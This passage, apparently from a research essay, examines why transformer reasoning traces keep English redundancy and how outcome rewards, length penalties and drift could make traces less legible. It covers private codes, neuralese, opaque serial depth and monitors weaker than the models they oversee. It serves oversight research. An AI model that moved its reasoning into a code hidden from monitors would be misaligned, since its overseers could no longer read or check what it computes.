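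A newer experiment compared children and adults directly. In *Agreement Marking May Facilitate Noun Class Learning in Children But Not Adults*, Tal, Smith and Culbertson (2026) taught 56 children aged five to seven and 100 adults a language with two noun classes, one for aliens and one for planets. Each class had its own ending, such as *-po*. The word for "two" repeated the noun's ending in one version of the language (*mibipo dupo*) but not in the other (*mibipo du*). The learners then had to supply noun endings hidden by a cough.

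Repeating the ending made no overall difference. On nouns that the learners had never heard, it raised children's accuracy by an estimated 11.7 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from −5.5 to 28.7. The estimate for adults was almost zero. The children had also barely learned the repetition, so it is unclear how it could have helped them. Their estimated accuracy in choosing the matching ending for "two" was 63%, with an interval that included the 50% expected from guessing. However, the test was demanding, and the children had heard the language only briefly.

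These experiments give some support to the idea that redundant grammar helps children, but very little to the idea that it helps adults. Part of the disagreement may come from treating two kinds of learning as one. Repeating a noun's class on other words gives learners more evidence about the noun, but they also have to learn the rule for repeating it. Leufkens (2020), in *A functionalist typology of redundancy*, uses this distinction to explain why linguists have described redundancy as both a help and a burden to learners.

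### What new learners do to a language

Learners also change the languages they learn. In iterated learning experiments, one person learns a small invented language, and the next person learns from what the first one produces, as children learn from adults who were once learners themselves. *Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure* (Kirby, Tamariz and colleagues, 2015) used simulations and experiments of this kind to study how learning favours languages with short descriptions while communication favours languages that can express many meanings.

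Either pressure alone gives a poor result. A language with one word for everything is very easy to learn but useless. If each meaning has its own unrelated word, the language is expressive, but learners have to memorise every word. Naming objects in ten shapes and ten colours would take 100 words, or only 20 if each name combined a shape word with a colour word. Learners of the combined system could also understand names they had never heard. Kirby and colleagues found that this kind of structure emerged under both pressures, when pairs of people used a language to communicate and new pairs then learned it from them. It did not emerge when the same two people kept using the language with each other. This may matter for reasoning traces, which might have no newcomers to learn them.

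"Compression" here means shortening the description of a language's rules, which learners favour, whereas Huffman coding shortens the messages. A Huffman code for 100 objects would save space, but its strings need not have parts that stand for shape or colour, so a learner might have to memorise all 100 strings.

A preference for short rules can also remove redundancy. In *Balancing Effort and Information Transmission During Language Acquisition* (2017), learners studied a language with optional case endings. Kenanidis and colleagues report that when fixed word order made the endings redundant, English speakers tended to drop them from their own sentences, although two-thirds of the sentences they had heard included them. New learners thus seem to preserve regular patterns better than repeated information.

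Learnability can't explain everything about languages. In *Why is language well-designed for communication?*, Dessalles (2008) argues that the easiest language to learn would have few words, each with a clear and separate meaning, and that these words would resemble what they stand for. Real languages have tens of thousands of words, many with nearly the same meaning, and most don't resemble what they stand for. Kirby and colleagues can attribute the size of vocabularies to the pressure to be expressive, but this doesn't obviously explain the near-synonyms.

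### Redundancy that may serve nobody

Some redundancy may have no present use. Leufkens examined grammars of 50 varied languages for four types of redundancy in which a separate word and a grammatical marker express the same information. The table counts only languages that have both the word and the marker, and for which Leufkens had data.

| Repeated information | Example | Languages that allow it |
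|---|---|---|
| Who the subject is | she speaks | 35 of 35 |
| Time | he arrived yesterday | 25 of 25 |
| Negation | ain't nobody got time | 7 of 8 |
| Plural | three linguists | 18 of 44 |

More than half of these languages forbid a plural ending after a number, which would be odd if redundancy were valuable everywhere. Leufkens explains the pattern by distinguishing purposeful from accidental redundancy. Speakers sometimes repeat information on purpose, for instance to stress a negation. But a speaker who says "he arrived yesterday" uses "yesterday" to be precise and the past tense because English requires it, so the repetition is accidental. Where grammar gives speakers a choice, they may avoid the repetition, as speakers of Imbabura Quechua in Ecuador do by leaving out the plural marker after a number.

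Redundancy that once served a purpose can become a habit. Speakers add a word to strengthen a negation, and over generations the word stops adding emphasis and becomes compulsory. For a time the language may require both markers. Eventually the older one may disappear, and the cycle can start again. French speakers once added *pas*, "step", to the negative *ne* for emphasis. Today *pas* is the main sign of negation, and people often drop *ne* in conversation.

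This history explains where a redundant marker came from, but the marker may still be useful. A speaker who makes a verb agree with its subject only because grammar requires it still helps a listener who missed the subject's ending. Leufkens relied on grammars and speakers' explanations, and did not measure effects on processing or learning, which speakers may not notice.

A marker's survival is weak evidence that it is useful, because speakers can keep using a compulsory marker out of habit. Comparisons between languages offer a little more evidence. Tal and colleagues describe a finding by Lupyan and Dale that languages with a higher proportion of adult learners are less likely to have agreement on nouns or verbs. This could be because agreement helps children but burdens adults or, more simply, because agreement helps nobody and adults are worse at learning it.

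A better test is to remove the marker. People should learn and understand the language just as well without it if it is only residue, but less well if it is useful, especially where they need the information most. Tal and colleagues cite an experiment by Caballero and Kapatsinski on Choguita Rarámuri, a language of northern Mexico in which a second suffix can repeat the meaning of the first. The extra suffix helped listeners recognise ambiguous words but made unambiguous ones harder to recognise.

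Removing a marker can also confuse people merely because they are used to it. English speakers would stumble over "she write" even if the *-s* had never helped anyone. Tal and Arnon avoided this problem by teaching each group only one version of the language, so the learners without *-pazz* never came to expect it.

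## Which of these functions apply to a transformer

Redundancy helps people only under certain conditions. Repetition protects a message that may be damaged in transit, and it helps people who are still learning the language. A transformer that reasons in text meets some of these conditions, but often in a different form, so the same pressure may protect a different part of the text than it does in human language.

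### Mistakes instead of noise

A transformer reads its own trace without transmission errors. Once the program has sampled a token, the model receives exactly that token at every later step, whereas a person listening in a noisy room can miss an *s*. Errors arise earlier, when the model computes a wrong probability or when random sampling picks an unlikely token. If the wrong continuations have a combined probability of 0.1% at each point, about one token in a thousand will be wrong.

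Rare slips add up over a long trace. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the standard formula: a process that gets each step right with probability *p* gets *t* steps right with probability *p*ᵗ. For a trace of 2,000 tokens, the chance of no slip is

0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 13.5%

Suppose that the model also checks its work and repairs 90% of its slips. One token in 10,000 is now an uncorrected slip, and the chance of finishing without one is

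0.9999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 82%

Checks add tokens and can contain errors themselves. But even if they doubled the trace to 4,000 tokens with the same error rate throughout, the chance would still be 67%.

This calculation assumes that slips are independent, that they are equally likely everywhere and that any uncorrected one ruins the answer. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that most tokens matter little. They cite a measurement in which only about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depended much on distant context. If only 9% of the 2,000 tokens, or 180, could ruin the answer, the chance of success would be 84% with no checks. The paper combines results from earlier studies, and nobody has yet measured all the quantities in its model on one set of tasks.

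Errors also make further errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Planting errors in a model's earlier answers led it to make more errors later. Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning did not show this effect. However, the set-up removed their reasoning from earlier turns, and the models didn't refer to their old answers, so errors within the current trace may still affect them.

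In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took 600 mathematics problems that nine open models had all solved, interrupted each model's trace and inserted a wrong step, a false fact or irrelevant text. The models usually recovered. Sentences expressing doubt, such as "Wait, that's not quite right", became more common just after the interruption and returned to their normal level within about five sentences.

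Phrases that express doubt add nothing to the mathematics, but they seem to be useful. When another model rewrote the traces in a more assertive style with the same content, the share of sentences expressing doubt fell from 15% to about 7%, and accuracy fell more consistently than after any other change. The rewriting may have changed more than the doubt, but in a separate test on logic problems, adding only "Wait" after an interruption raised the recovery rate in most cases.

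Even unreliable checks can improve a model's accuracy. In *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025) analysed a model that judges each of its steps and retries those it judges wrong. They proved that, with unlimited retries, this improves accuracy whenever the judgement is better than guessing. For example, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time solves a ten-step problem 35% of the time without checks. If its checks misjudge 40% of good steps and 40% of bad ones, it accepts 54 good steps and 4 bad ones out of every 100, so 93% of the accepted steps are right. It then solves the problem 49% of the time, but attempts about 17 steps instead of ten.

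Yu and colleagues also trained tiny transformers to multiply numbers and solve Sudoku puzzles using only symbols. Checking usually helped these models too, so its benefit doesn't depend on English grammar. Reinforcement learning could make the checks more frequent, but it didn't make them much better. The models mostly learned to reject fewer good steps while accepting more bad ones.

Most checks in real traces find nothing wrong. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) reports that 85–95% of rechecks confirmed the earlier reasoning, and *First Try Matters* (2025) reports that, in most cases, under 2% of reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one. This may be partly because slips are rare. If the model slips on 0.1% of tokens, a 50-token passage contains no slip 95% of the time, so even a perfect check would usually have nothing to correct. But *How Much Thinking is Enough?* found that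 models could skip an average of 61–93% of the steps in correct traces and still give the right answer. Some of these steps were sensible precautions, but so much repetition is hard to explain by precaution alone.

Models may also catch far fewer than 90% of their own slips. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often leave an error uncorrected in their own text but correct the same error when someone else presents it. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) reports an average rate of 64.5% for this blind spot across 14 models without reasoning training. A check that missed 64.5% of slips would raise the 13.5% in the first calculation only to about 28%.

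Grammar offers much less protection than checking. In the noisy room, the speaker chose both "gifts" and "are" before the listener missed the *s*, so "are" is separate evidence of the plural. In a trace, the slip influences what follows. A model that has written "gift" by mistake will tend to continue with "is", which repeats the error instead of exposing it. Similarly, if the model has written that 17 times 20 is 348, repeating 348 won't help, but dividing it by 20 will reveal the mistake. Restating the original question can also help, because the model can compare its working with the question.

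This argument is an inference from how models generate text, but an experiment on school mathematics problems is consistent with it. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models on traces in which 10% of the tokens in some sentences were shuffled. These models were nearly as accurate as models trained on clean traces. Restating and checking steps is therefore a useful guard against a model's mistakes, but keeping articles and verb endings adds little protection.

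Writing in tokens also removes some noise inside the network. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Zou, Xiong and Liu, 2026) compares written reasoning with latent reasoning, in which a model passes itself vectors (long lists of numbers) instead of words. Small disturbances in these numbers carry over to the next step and accumulate. A model that always writes its most probable token discards any disturbance too small to change that choice. Random sampling weakens this protection, because a small change in the probabilities can change the token drawn. The protection may be why written reasoning scored 42.9% on school arithmetic problems and latent reasoning 34.1%. But a private code made of tokens would give the same protection, so this is not a reason to write in English specifically.

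### How much work a token buys

In a forward pass, a transformer runs a token through a stack of layers, often several dozen, to predict the next token. In each layer, an operation called attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text. People take longer over a surprising word, but a standard transformer uses the same number of layers for every token, so it has no need to spread information evenly to avoid overload.

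A transformer is limited mainly in how many operations it can do one after another, each using the result of the last. Within the network, information can move up to higher layers and forward to later positions, but never back down to a lower layer. It can return to the first layer only when the model writes a token and reads it in on the next pass, so long calculations have to go through written tokens.

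Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, proposed measuring the longest chain of operations that a model can carry out without passing through something readable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, estimate it for a standard transformer as

depth ≈ *L* × (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *S* + 17)

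where *L* is the number of layers, *d* the length of the vector at each position and *S* the number of tokens in the text, with both logarithms rounded up. With 60 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and a text of 65,536 tokens, the depth is 60 × (48 + 16 + 17), or 4,860 operations. Doubling the length of the text adds only 60. A model can write for as long as it likes, but it can't do a much longer calculation without using the text.

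*Reflections on Neuralese*, an essay on reasoning without words, explains that written reasoning makes a model's computation deeper, because later passes can build on the results in the text. It also makes the computation wider, because the model does a full pass for every token and later tokens can use what it computed there. A predictable word such as "the" therefore adds parallel computation. But it does little to extend a chain of reasoning, because the next pass could easily have guessed the word, which therefore gives it almost no new information.

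Surprisal alone can't identify the words that contribute little, because intermediate results can be predictable and still essential. In the working for 17 × 24, the 340 has a surprisal close to zero, but writing it lets the next forward pass start from the result of a multiplication. A more useful measure is how much computation the model needed to predict the token. If this inference is right, formal redundancy is mostly dispensable, because a few layers are enough to predict most articles and endings.

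Experiments broadly support this distinction. In the running-total task, Sinha and colleagues found that even very large models could add no more than about six numbers in one turn when they had to answer immediately. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning version, added more than 100. A network could in principle add many numbers in parallel, so these limits reflect what the models had learned as well as their depth. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang and Reid, 2026) compared shorter and longer traces in which the same model followed the same plan, and concluded from 25 models that the content of a trace matters, rather than its length. Extra width can still help on some tasks, and *Reflections on Neuralese* mentions that models sometimes answer better after writing a row of dots.

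Memory also limits a transformer less than it limits a person. Attention gives a model access to every token still in its context, the text it can currently read. When Sinha and colleagues replaced all of a model's earlier answers with correct ones, the largest models were still nearly perfect at the hundredth turn, but smaller models did worse than they had at the start.

Although a transformer can access its earlier text, Arbuzov and colleagues cite evidence that models give too little attention to the middle of a long text. Repeating an important result near where the model will use it may therefore help, although attention makes repetition less necessary than it is in speech. Restating matters more for agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks) if they replace their earlier text with a summary to save space, because they lose anything the summary leaves out, much like a listener who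 has forgotten the start of a conversation.

### Reaching a code that nobody has taught

The same weights write and interpret a model's trace, so the model already has what Futrell calls the key and doesn't have to decipher the text. An outsider couldn't decipher a fully compressed code, because it contains no information about its key, but a model that already used the code could still read it.

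The model would have to learn the code first, so learnability matters here too. For example, the code word "plum" might stand for "multiply by splitting the second number". The first time the model happens to write "plum" instead of the instruction, it has not yet learned to interpret the word that way, so the attempt will probably fail and training will make "plum" less likely. The abbreviation is useful only after the model's writing and reading have both changed. If a code needed three such changes at once, and each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring, all three would occur together in one attempt in a billion.

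Leaving out "the" is much easier for a model to learn than a completely new code, because the shorter sentence works the first time the model tries it. A word can also take on a slightly broader meaning and remain useful, and many small shifts could eventually carry it far from ordinary English. This suggests that training will produce telegraphic shortening and language drift more readily than a completely new code. A private code could still develop through a long series of small changes, each useful by itself.

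Latent reasoning offers a partial test because the model could not have learned its code of vectors from human text. Zou and colleagues discuss Coconut, a method that starts with written reasoning and replaces one step at a time with a vector. Models trained in these stages scored 99.8% on a set of logic puzzles. Models trained without the stages scored 52.4%, below the 93.8% scored by models that answered without reasoning. The training used worked examples, not rewards, so it is only an analogy for reinforcement learning, but it suggests that a new code can work well and still be hard to learn without intermediate stages.

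Developers often train one model on the traces of another, a process called distillation. The new model is then a newcomer, in the sense of the iterated learning experiments. A confusing code might be harder for it to learn, and a developer who kept only the traces that worked well as training data would then favour regular and readable ones. The original model's own training doesn't apply this pressure, because its reward doesn't depend on how well a successor learns.

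The same applies to monitors, which may be weaker than the models they oversee. For now, models seem able to use each other's traces. Von Recum and colleagues had one model continue another's trace after an interruption. On 97.1% of problems, QwQ-32B, a relatively strong model, usually reached the right answer when it continued a much smaller model's traces. The figure was 99.3% when it continued its own. The small model did about as well with QwQ-32B's traces as with its own. But these models all wrote ordinary language, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would handle a private code.

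### No listener, but a human starting point

When the reward depends only on the outcome, nobody has to understand the trace. Clear wording can become necessary again if a reader's judgement affects the reward, such as when a person or another model grades the trace for clarity.

Even without a reader, the model still tends to imitate human text. Sheffield and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning mostly searches among variations on what the model already writes. Redundant English could therefore persist through inertia even if it serves no purpose, as old markers do in human grammar. Whether it does depends on the details of the reward.

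*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, an essay from the research group Aether, collects arguments on whether developers will overcome this inertia and move to models that reason in vectors, a practice often called neuralese. The main argument in favour is that writing a token discards most of what the model has computed. A choice among 100,000 tokens carries at most log₂ 100,000, or 16.6 bits, while the vector behind it contains thousands of numbers of about 16 bits each. A model that could use both vectors and words could also do everything a words-only model can. And as developers spend more on reinforcement learning, the head start that human text gives to written reasoning may matter less.

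On the other side, the essay describes natural language as a strong local optimum, meaning that small departures from it make a model worse even if something better exists further away. Nearly all training text spells out its reasoning in words, and there is no similar body of reasoning in vectors. Models have to write essays and code for people anyway, so they would have to translate from a separate inner language. Reasoning in vectors also slows training, because a transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once, but a model that feeds its vectors back into itself has to work through them in order. Developers and customers also value readable traces for finding faults.

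The argument from lost information is much weaker for a private code made of tokens, because such a code is also limited to 16.6 bits per token. The stories in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* carried about 3.7 bits per token, so even a perfect code would carry only four or five times as much, compared with thousands of times for vectors. A perfect code would also have to make every token equally likely at every point, which would make it extremely unlike human text. Developers who want much more capacity have a stronger reason to change the network than to wait for training to produce a denser language.

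Such changes could also reduce the need to write out intermediate results. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) studies a Google model that repeatedly revises a whole block of text instead of writing one token at a time. Its hidden chain of operations can be up to 28.6 times as long as that of a comparable standard model if people can't interpret its intermediate states, but only 1.1 times as long if they can. Sheffield and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may pass information through the same layers more than once before writing a token. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of the model's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, it would still need to write out intermediate results for long calculations.

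### What each function predicts

The predictions in this table are inferences from the arguments above. They concern models that reason in tokens and have standard transformer designs.

| Function in human language | Does it carry over? | What it protects in a trace | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection against noise | Partly: the model's own mistakes replace noise | Checks, recalculated results and expressions of doubt | Removing checks lowers accuracy, especially on long problems; removing articles and agreement barely does |
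| Keeping within processing limits | In a different form: the limit is on consecutive operations, not on surprising words | Written intermediate results, even predictable ones | Leaving out steps that the model can't do in one pass lowers accuracy; telegraphic wording mostly does not |
| Coping with limited memory | Weakly, but more in very long tasks | Restated goals and results | Restating helps most in long texts and after the model has replaced earlier text with a summary |
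| Helping learners | Not when a model reads its own trace, but when training changes its code or another model learns from it | Continuity with familiar words and meanings | Telegraphic shortening and drift appear before a private code; training in stages can lead further from English |
| Being understood by a listener | Only if the reward depends on a separate reader | Legibility | Legibility can decline without any loss of accuracy, and rewarding it can restore it |
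| None: habit inherited from human text | Yes | Any familiar wording, useful or not | English persists until some pressure or random drift changes it, and much of its formal redundancy can go without harm |

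## What outcome rewards and length penalties permit

English may persist in reasoning traces because models start with it and nothing pushes them away from it. This depends on how the reward treats words that the answer doesn't need. A length penalty lowers the reward for using them, but under an outcome reward alone, whether they stay depends on habit and chance.

### Words that make no difference to the answer

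Suppose that at some point in a trace a model writes "so" with probability *p* and otherwise writes "thus". Averaged over many attempts, the push towards "so" is proportional to

*p* (1 − *p*) × (average reward after "so" − average reward after "thus")

The average push is zero if attempts succeed equally often with "so" and "thus", as with the "hmm" in the introduction. If they succeeded 30% of the time after "so" and 20% after "thus", "so" would slowly become more common.

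*Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) defines a token's advantage as the expected reward after the model writes it minus the expected reward just before. A token that doesn't change the expected reward therefore has an advantage of zero. Training programs usually credit the whole response instead of calculating each token's advantage, but the errors cancel on average. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) proves that adding an amount to a token's credit doesn't change the expected update if the amount depends only on the preceding text.

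Even if training doesn't push a word's probability up or down on average, the word can still become more or less common by chance. If the few right answers in one group happen to contain "so", its probability rises, and such accidents can add up over thousands of updates. A word that has become very rare seldom appears in an attempt, so training seldom has a chance to restore it. This resembles genetic drift, in which a gene variant with no effect spreads or dies out by chance. A word's meaning can also change. If a model writes "profit" where people would write "revenue" but still gets the sum right, the reward doesn't correct the word choice.

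Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, rewarded answers at random, so that no word could affect the reward. The variety of the models' outputs fell, although a simple calculation predicts that it should stay the same. They attribute this to clipping, a standard safeguard that limits how much a token's probability can change in one update. With a limit of 20%, a token can go from 50% to 60%, but a token at 1% can only reach 1.2%. Clipping made the outputs more uniform without teaching the models anything useful about right answers. Training can therefore make a model settle on wording that the reward never favoured.

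Random rewards can also change a model's abilities. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took two versions of the open model OLMo-2, from shortly before and shortly after its developers began adding more specialised training text. They trained both on the same responses with the same random rewards, 16 times each. When the later version had written the responses, it gained an average of 13.7 percentage points on arithmetic problems, while the earlier version gained 2.9. So the result depends heavily on the starting model, and updates that average to zero at each step can still produce a systematic change. They measured accuracy, not wording, so their experiment doesn't show how much the wording of a trace would change.

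Training probably has little effect on most tokens. *Momentum for Reasoning* (2026) reports that 5% of tokens account for about half of the total gradient, the signal used to adjust the model's weights, and 10% account for about 70%. These were mostly tokens where the model was unsure what to write. A predictable "the" gets only a weak push in either direction, which makes it more likely to survive.

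### Reasoning that has outlived its use

Some passages survive because they used to accompany reward. Researchers call this vestigial reasoning, by analogy with organs that a species no longer needs.

A model learning to rotate grids of numbers might at first succeed in 50% of attempts where it writes out every row and 20% of attempts where it doesn't, so training makes it write out the rows almost every time. With further training, it might learn to rotate the grid without writing anything down, so that both kinds of attempt succeed 90% of the time. Training then neither favours nor discourages writing out the rows, so the model may continue to do it indefinitely.

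A passage can also appear in a rewarded trace by luck, especially on hard questions. If only one of 16 attempts is right, its advantage is +3.9, compared with −0.26 for each of the others, so training strongly reinforces even its irrelevant phrases. These accidents should cancel out over many questions, but a model may have few successes of a particular kind. Because the same weights produce every trace, a check that is useful in algebra may also spread to questions where it serves no purpose.

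*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a model's answer depends on its reasoning trace. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 40 kinds of puzzle with an outcome reward. They then cut the trace short at each token, made the model answer immediately, and recorded how much the probability of its final answer differed from that answer's probability after the full trace. A score of zero means the model would have given the same answer without the trace.

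This score fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. The researchers also removed any explicit statement of the answer from the traces, asked a stronger model to answer from the trace alone, and checked whether seeing the question changed its response. By this measure, traces became less informative on 17 tasks. On a grid-rearranging task, accuracy improved while the traces shrank to vague plans with no intermediate grids.

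If a trace is vestigial, a model should learn the task equally well without it. Yu and colleagues therefore trained more copies of the model to answer without reasoning first. On the tasks where both scores ended below 0.15, these copies did about as well as the ones that reasoned, and on average slightly better. On the other tasks, reasoning raised accuracy by 18 percentage points. This is good evidence that outcome rewards can leave a model writing text it doesn't need. This is probably less common in leading models than in these experiments, because the puzzles were often easy enough for a small model to solve without reasoning.

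### A price on every token

An outcome reward can weakly penalize length, because an attempt that reaches the token limit before giving an answer usually gets no reward. Extra words below the limit do not reduce the reward. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) set a limit of about 16,000 tokens, which fewer than 10% of attempts exceeded at the start of training.

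A length penalty charges for every token. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, proposed a formula that researchers still use:

*R* = accuracy × (1 − α · sigmoid(*z*))

Accuracy is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the penalty. *z* is the difference between the attempt's length and the mean length of the correct attempts at the same question, divided by the standard deviation of those correct attempts' lengths. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), converts *z* to a number between 0 and 1, which limits the penalty even for an extremely long attempt.

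Suppose α is 0.4 and a model makes four attempts at a question, all correct. The attempts have a mean length of 1,000 tokens and a standard deviation of 187. An attempt's advantage here is its reward minus the average reward of the other three.

| Tokens | *z* | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | −1.07 | 0.90 | +0.12 |
| 900 | −0.53 | 0.85 | +0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.80 | −0.01 |
| 1,300 | +1.60 | 0.67 | −0.18 |

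Training makes the longest attempt less likely even though its answer is correct. If the group also contained four wrong attempts, all four correct ones would have a positive advantage, but the shortest would still have the largest advantage.

With the mean and spread held fixed, cutting a trace from 1,000 tokens to 800 raises the reward for a right answer from 0.80 to 0.90. The shorter trace earns a higher average reward unless accuracy falls by more than about 11% in relative terms, for example from 90% to 80%. Near the mean, leaving out a single "the" adds about 0.0005 to the reward for a right answer, which raises the average reward unless accuracy falls by more than about 0.07% in relative terms. The reward therefore favors keeping a redundant word only if it helps accuracy at least slightly.

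The pressure to shorten traces continues even after they become short. If all four attempts shrank to half their length, their *z* scores and rewards would not change, and the shortest would still earn the most. The shortening would stop only if accuracy fell or there were no shorter attempts to reinforce.

A small α doesn't guarantee a weak penalty either. Many training methods divide advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When every attempt is right, the rewards differ only because of the penalty, so this division cancels α. The shortest attempt in the table would get an advantage of +1.08 whether α was 0.4 or 0.05. When Arora and Zanette tried dividing this way, length and accuracy both fell sharply, so they left the division out of their main method, which cut length substantially with little loss of accuracy.

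They also prove that, in an idealised setting, the penalty does not reduce accuracy, because even the longest right answer gets a higher reward than a wrong one. The proof assumes that a model can give any response to any question, like a lookup table. Such a model would not need a trace and could maximise its reward by stating the answer at once, so the proof can't show how much a transformer can leave out of its trace before it starts to make mistakes.

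The length penalty depends only on the number of tokens, so an article such as "the", which any reader could restore, is penalized as much as the number on which the whole answer depends. Among the five versions of 17 × 24 in the introduction, the telegraphic one and the one with a step left out were about equally long. They would receive almost the same penalty, and only their effect on accuracy would favour one over the other. The version with shifted meanings was as long as the full English version, so shifting the meanings would not reduce the penalty.

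Counting tokens also makes some kinds of shortening pointless. Common words such as "therefore" are usually single tokens, so abbreviating them saves nothing, and an unusual abbreviation may take two. Dropping words, skipping checks and leaving out steps save tokens immediately. A denser code could save more, but the model would first have to learn to use it.

### Three theorems about language drift

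A length penalty gives a model a reason to change its language. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, argue that an outcome reward is enough to let the language drift without limit. They were partly responding to the odd vocabulary of some released models. They define the drift of a model π as

LD(π) = E[KL(P_HL(· | *x*) ‖ π(· | *x*))]

P_HL is the distribution of traces and answers that people would write for a question *x*, and E is the average over questions. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions:

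KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P* log (*P* / *Q*)

Drift here measures, in bits, how much worse the model predicts human text than a perfect predictor would, so a loss of variety counts as drift. If people use two phrasings equally often and the model uses them 90% and 10% of the time, the drift is 0.74 bits. If the model never uses the second phrasing, the drift is infinite, even if the first is flawless English.

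The first theorem concerns outcome rewards. Sullivan and Koller represent a training run as any series of models, π₀ to πₙ, in which the expected reward never falls. They prove that

sup LD(πₙ) = ∞

where "sup" means the upper limit over all such runs. To prove this, they imagine a model that writes the least human-like trace possible and then gives the best answer. Mixing more and more of this model into the starting one never lowers the reward, but drift grows without limit.

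The second theorem concerns supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example texts. Here drift has a finite limit γ:

sup LD(πₙ) ≤ γ < ∞

The examples stay the same throughout training, so there is a limit to how far a model that keeps getting better at predicting them can move from them. But that limit could be enormous, because it depends on the largest ratio, over all possible texts, between how likely people are to write a text and how likely it is to appear among the examples. Supervised training on examples in a private code would also teach the model that code.

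The third theorem is the most worrying for oversight. For every limit ε on drift, there is a looser limit δ that allows a higher reward:

max *R*(π) for LD(π) ≤ δ  >  max *R*(π) for LD(π) ≤ ε

Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers can't restrict drift without also restricting performance.

### What the theorems leave open

The first theorem shows that drift is possible, but not that it will happen, as Sullivan and Koller acknowledge. A series of models can have rising rewards even if no training algorithm would ever produce it. The proof also assumes that a model can give the right answer after any trace, however meaningless. A transformer often needs to write down intermediate results, so on hard problems an arbitrary trace would lower its reward.

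The third theorem has a different weakness, because it can hold even if the language of the traces never changes. People sometimes give wrong answers. A model that never does so has infinite drift by the definition, since it gives zero probability to something that people write. Suppose that people answer a question correctly 90% of the time, and that a model copies their traces but picks the ones that lead to right answers more often:

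| Model's accuracy | Drift |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0 bits |
| 99.9% | 0.53 bits |
| 99.9999% | 1.52 bits |
| 100% | infinite |

A person might have written any of the traces in this example. Drift approaches infinity only because errors disappear, and it rises by about one bit each time errors become a thousand times rarer.

Sullivan and Koller recognise that changes in the answers alone can satisfy the theorem, but argue that these still count as drift, because a model that kept people's usual reasoning on a problem they usually get wrong, but gave right answers, would have to be interpreting the words differently. This concern is reasonable for a model that keeps the same mixture of traces, but it doesn't apply to one that more often writes the rare correct human trace, or that finds a new argument and explains it in ordinary English. The theorem therefore doesn't establish a trade-off between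 accuracy and legibility, and they report no experiment that tests it.

### Thirty small training runs

Their experiments address the narrower hypothesis that drift occurs when a task is new to a model. If the model can already solve the task, training only has to make its existing good behaviour more frequent. Otherwise the model has to find new behaviour, and it may start using unusual language in the process.

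Sullivan and Koller used three small models trained only to predict text: Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. They trained each on GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems, five times with an outcome reward and five times on worked solutions, for a total of 30 runs. The reward had no length penalty, but responses could contain at most 256 tokens.

To estimate legibility, they cut each trace at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length, and gave the pieces to three other small models without the question. These models had to predict the first model's answer, whether or not it was correct. The last column compares their success rates on the two kinds of trace, using the area between the two curves. A negative number means the traces from reinforcement learning were harder to follow.

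| Model | Accuracy before training | After reinforcement learning | After worked solutions | Difference in legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 |

The accuracy before training includes right answers that a model followed with another question it had invented. Much of Qwen's improvement came from learning to stop after the answer, while Llama and Gemma had to learn more of the arithmetic. As predicted, only Llama and Gemma became harder to follow than their counterparts trained on worked solutions. The differences were similar when Sullivan and Koller compared versions with nearly equal accuracy.

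They then had other runs of each model read the traces. Traces from reinforcement learning were again harder to follow for Llama (−0.17) and Gemma (−0.09), which suggests that each run had developed its own patterns. For Qwen they were easier (+0.56). These traces still affected the model's answer, since replacing one with a trace from another question made the original answer much less likely.

The traces are only mildly strange. One Llama model, asked about the price of grooming a dog, calls it "the cost of the dog" and still gets the right answer, a small shift in meaning that an outcome reward permits. In many of the other examples, drift added redundancy instead of removing it, making the traces wordier than the worked solutions. In a problem about shoes for three children, the model trained on worked solutions uses two short lines, while the one trained by reinforcement learning repeats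 "John's 3 children" again and again.

This wordiness also makes the legibility test harder to interpret. If a trace restates the facts before it calculates, a reader who sees the first 60% sees less of the calculation and will find the answer harder to guess, even if every sentence is clear. Sullivan and Koller also compared the two training methods with each other, not with the models before training, so the worked solutions may have made traces more legible, rather than reinforcement learning making them less legible.

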